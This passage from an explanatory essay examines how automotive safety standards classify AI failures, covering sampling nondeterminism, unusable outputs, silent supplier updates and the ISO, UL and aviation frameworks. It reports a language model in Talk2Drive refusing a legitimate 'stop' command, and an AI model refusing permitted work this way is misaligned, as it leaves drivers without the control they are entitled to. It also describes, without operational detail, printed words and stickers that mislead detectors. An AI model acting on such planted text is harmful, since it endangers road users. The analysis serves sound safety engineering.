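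Engineers who use a supplied model therefore have fewer remedies, and sometimes none is adequate. In that case, they should not let the model decide when to brake. The third premise holds if it means that the category narrows the search for a remedy, but not if it means that an adequate remedy always exists.

### Random and systematic failures

Functional safety standards also divide failures into random and systematic ones. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable moment, for example when a worn connection breaks, and engineers use its rate in their calculations. A systematic failure, in the definition reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. Engineers have traditionally tried to prevent systematic failures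 through careful development and have not assigned them a rate.

A missed tyre has features of both systematic and random failures. Most detectors with fixed settings miss the same tyre every time they process the same image, which makes the failure systematic. On the road, though, the light, the distance and the tyre itself keep changing, so the misses look random and engineers can measure how often they occur. ISO/IEC TR 5469 similarly notes that models are often deterministic although their output seems probabilistic. It calls extending statistical methods from hardware failures to the operating environment "relatively novel".

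Treating the misses as random hardware failures would lead to the wrong remedy. A second computer protects against a breakdown of the first because the two rarely break down at once. But if a detector misses 1% of tyres, a second copy that processes the same images misses the same tyres, so the pair still misses 1%. Engineers need a different model or sensor, which helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. The miss rate is useful for estimating risk, but the misses need a remedy suited to systematic failures.

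### Different answers to the same image

Some models can give different answers to the same input. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues ran their self-check experiment a second time on the same 1,000 images. Judging from their counts, LLaVA produced 690 correct lists in the first run and 684 in the second, so at least six images had a correct list in one run and a faulty one in the other. A likely reason is that language models often choose each token at random, weighted by the probabilities they calculate.

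An error caused by random token sampling isn't a random hardware failure, because no part has worn out or broken. Sampling is a design choice, and engineers can often turn it off by making the model always choose the most probable token. That makes tests repeatable but doesn't necessarily make the car safer. Suppose a pedestrian appears in three nearly identical frames, and the model assigns a 45% probability to reporting the pedestrian in each. If it samples separately for each frame, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.55³, or 83%. If it always chooses the more probable answer, it never reports the pedestrian. Sampling is worse when there is no pedestrian and the model assigns a 10% probability to reporting one. It then produces a false report in about one frame in ten, while always choosing the more probable answer produces none.

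Patel and colleagues treat inconsistent behaviour with similar inputs as a lack of robustness, which can lead to a performance insufficiency. Different answers to an identical image fit the same category. However, they are harder to reconcile with the idea of a triggering condition, because the scene is the same in both runs and can't explain why only one of them failed. Engineers can solve this by treating a condition as something that raises the probability of a miss, as in a Bayesian network.

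### Refusals and unusable answers

A vision-language model can also reject an image instead of answering. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues mention this as a third type of hallucination, besides inventing and missing objects, and could not understand the reasons for it. "Hallucination" is a poor name for this, since the model has made no false statement about the road.

Feakins and colleagues found a refusal in Talk2Drive, a system that transcribes a driver's speech and uses a language model to convert the text into a command that the vehicle carries out. They benchmarked four models with 30 standard commands for motorways, junctions and parking, and one model refused when told to stop. The experiment shows that this can happen, but the researchers stress that it does not show how often it would happen in ordinary driving.

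They attribute the refusal to value alignment, meaning how well a system's behaviour matches human values and intentions. ISO/PAS 8800 includes this concept but devotes only a few short sections to it. The supplier may have deliberately trained the model to refuse doubtful requests, but a carmaker needs it to answer. Measured against the car's specification, the refusal is a performance insufficiency. If nobody has specified what the car should do when the model gives no answer, there is also an insufficiency of specification.

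An answer in the wrong format causes a similar problem. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues prompted models to return only a comma-separated list of objects. If a model returned a correct sentence instead, a simple program might be unable to read it. The model has performed inadequately by ignoring the format. If the program then crashes or treats the unreadable answer as an empty road, it also has an ordinary software fault, which belongs under ISO 26262.

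The same prompt required an empty output when the model detected no relevant objects. This was harmless in an experiment, but a car couldn't distinguish a lost answer from a clear road. Engineers could require the word "none" for a clear road and treat anything else without a valid object name, including a refusal, as missing information. The car could then slow down or use another sensor. Engineers could also restrict the model to permitted words, but a model limited to seven object names couldn't report other objects, such as a mattress.

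### Updates that nobody announced

Suppose a delivery van sends pictures of blocked roads over the internet to a supplier's model, and the supplier replaces that model overnight. Nothing in the van has broken and the manufacturer has changed nothing, but the van's test results are now for a model that is no longer in use.

The update can introduce a malfunction, such as a new bug in the supplier's software, or a functional insufficiency, such as lower scores for tyres, but it is not itself either one. Existing standards cover its effects. ISO 21448 covers communication with a back office if it can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers interactions with AI outside the vehicle, but not the development of that AI. The manufacturer is therefore responsible for the new model's effects on the van, but neither standard regulates how the supplier trained the model.

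ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining, revalidating and reapproving a model, but the manufacturer can't start this process if it doesn't know that the model has changed. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes and provide access to a fixed version. The manufacturer can also send the model the same 200 stored images every morning. If the model is deterministic, any difference in its output means that something in the supplier's system has changed. If the model's output is partly random, the manufacturer would have to compare error rates, which takes more images and can miss small changes. The daily check only detects changes, so the manufacturer must still run the full tests to establish whether the changed model is safe.

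### Writing in the scene, misuse and attack

A cardboard box with the word "bicycle" printed on it might cause a detector to report a bicycle. The box could have fallen from a lorry, or someone could have put it there to mislead the car. The image and the detector's error are the same in both cases, but the standards treat them differently. Here are four cases near the boundary:

| What happens | How the standards treat it |
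|---|---|
| The printed box falls from a lorry | A triggering condition, covered by ISO 21448 |
| A driver stops watching the road because the car usually brakes in time | Reasonably foreseeable misuse, covered by ISO 21448 |
| An owner deletes "cardboard box" from the query list so that the car no longer brakes for litter | An intentional alteration, which does not count as reasonably foreseeable misuse |
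| Someone sticks a printed word on a bollard to mislead passing cars | An attack, outside ISO 21448 |

The text from the Bureau of Indian Standards distinguishes two kinds of malicious input. The first disrupts the software itself, for example by overflowing part of the memory, and existing security standards deal with it. The second leaves the software running correctly but makes the model compute a wrong output, which researchers have done with stickers on physical objects. Existing standards for systems without AI are not sufficient against this second kind.

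Intent matters because it changes how often the error occurs. If misleading boxes fall from lorries once in ten million kilometres, engineers can use that rate in a risk estimate. But an attacker can choose the worst place for such a box, such as just beyond a bend, and put one there every morning. Recorded drives and statistical bounds from ordinary traffic are therefore little help in estimating the risk of an attack.

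The model responds to printed words as if they were the objects they name, whether the box fell by accident or someone planted it. Engineers should record this weakness once as a functional insufficiency, then list the fallen box as a triggering condition and the planted box as a threat. Otherwise the safety and security teams may each treat stickers as the other's responsibility. The wording of the standards allows this gap because ISO assigns attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, and one could dispute whether a sticker on a bollard attacks the vehicle's security.

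### What the AI-specific standards add

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026, but it remains published. Its scope lists three causes of undesired behaviour in AI: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The last two are familiar, and the first applies the idea of a functional insufficiency to the AI's output, so failing to detect a tyre now has its own category within the AI component.

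According to ISO, the document handles malfunctions by adapting ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. It therefore keeps this division and adds detail within it, including classes of root causes and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. ISO also acknowledges that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements. Manufacturers must instead build a safety argument for each project, so the complaint about missing concrete guidance is still partly justified.

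The document also relies on results that may not exist. Hazard analysis is outside its scope, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises the assumption that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for its AI. This has not happened at level 3, where the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. Nolte and colleagues likewise find no method for connecting the vehicle analysis to the AI analysis. The error patterns of Czarnecki and Kuwajima are one attempt to connect the two.

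ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, classifies the technology instead of its errors. Class I contains AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods are known. One product can contain several classes, since the C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I while the network is Class II or III. The report also assigns usage levels. A detector whose bounding boxes feed directly into the braking system has the highest level, A1, because it is part of a safety-related system and can lead to automatic decisions.

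These classes apply to warehouse robots as well as cars, so they are useful where ISO 21448 doesn't apply. But a detector's class depends on the methods available for checking it, so a detector can move from Class III to Class II without getting better at finding tyres. The report also describes two changes that can occur after release. In data drift, the inputs start to differ from the training data, for example when a new type of delivery robot appears on the streets. In concept drift, the right output for an input changes, for example when a faster machine needs a larger safety distance. Both terms describe the resulting error more precisely than "unknown" does.

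A technical report such as TR 5469 can inform engineers but can't impose requirements. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) planned a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires the developer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The standard lists topics and pitfalls that the argument must address, and it requires indicators that show when a claim no longer holds. Suppose the developer claims that the detector never misses the same car for more than 20 consecutive frames. If a recording shows a miss of 25 frames, the claim is false even if nobody was harmed. This adds a category, absent from an ordinary list of errors, for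 observations that invalidate part of the safety argument.

### How aviation draws the line

The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is partly a convention of the car industry. In aircraft certification, by contrast, an "error" can be a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Leaving "mattress" off a query list would therefore count as a requirements error, and engineers would not need a separate standard for it.

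Learned models also cause difficulties for DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software. It assigns each program a level from A to E according to how severe the consequences of its failure could be. For the more critical levels, developers must trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and each piece of code back to a requirement. They can do this for a program that calculates fuel reserves, but no individual weight in a neural network corresponds to the requirement "report tyres".

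The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed adding learning assurance, most recently in a 2024 concept paper. Developers would have to show that their data represent the intended operating conditions and that the trained model performs well on new data. Like ISO/PAS 8800, the proposal adds evidence about data and training while leaving the older framework in place.

Aircraft engineers use failure rates in their calculations for hardware but traditionally assign none to software errors. A detector that misses 1% of the objects on a runway doesn't fit this practice well, because its misses have a measurable rate even though no part has failed. The car industry divides its standards differently but has the same difficulty classifying such misses as random or systematic failures.
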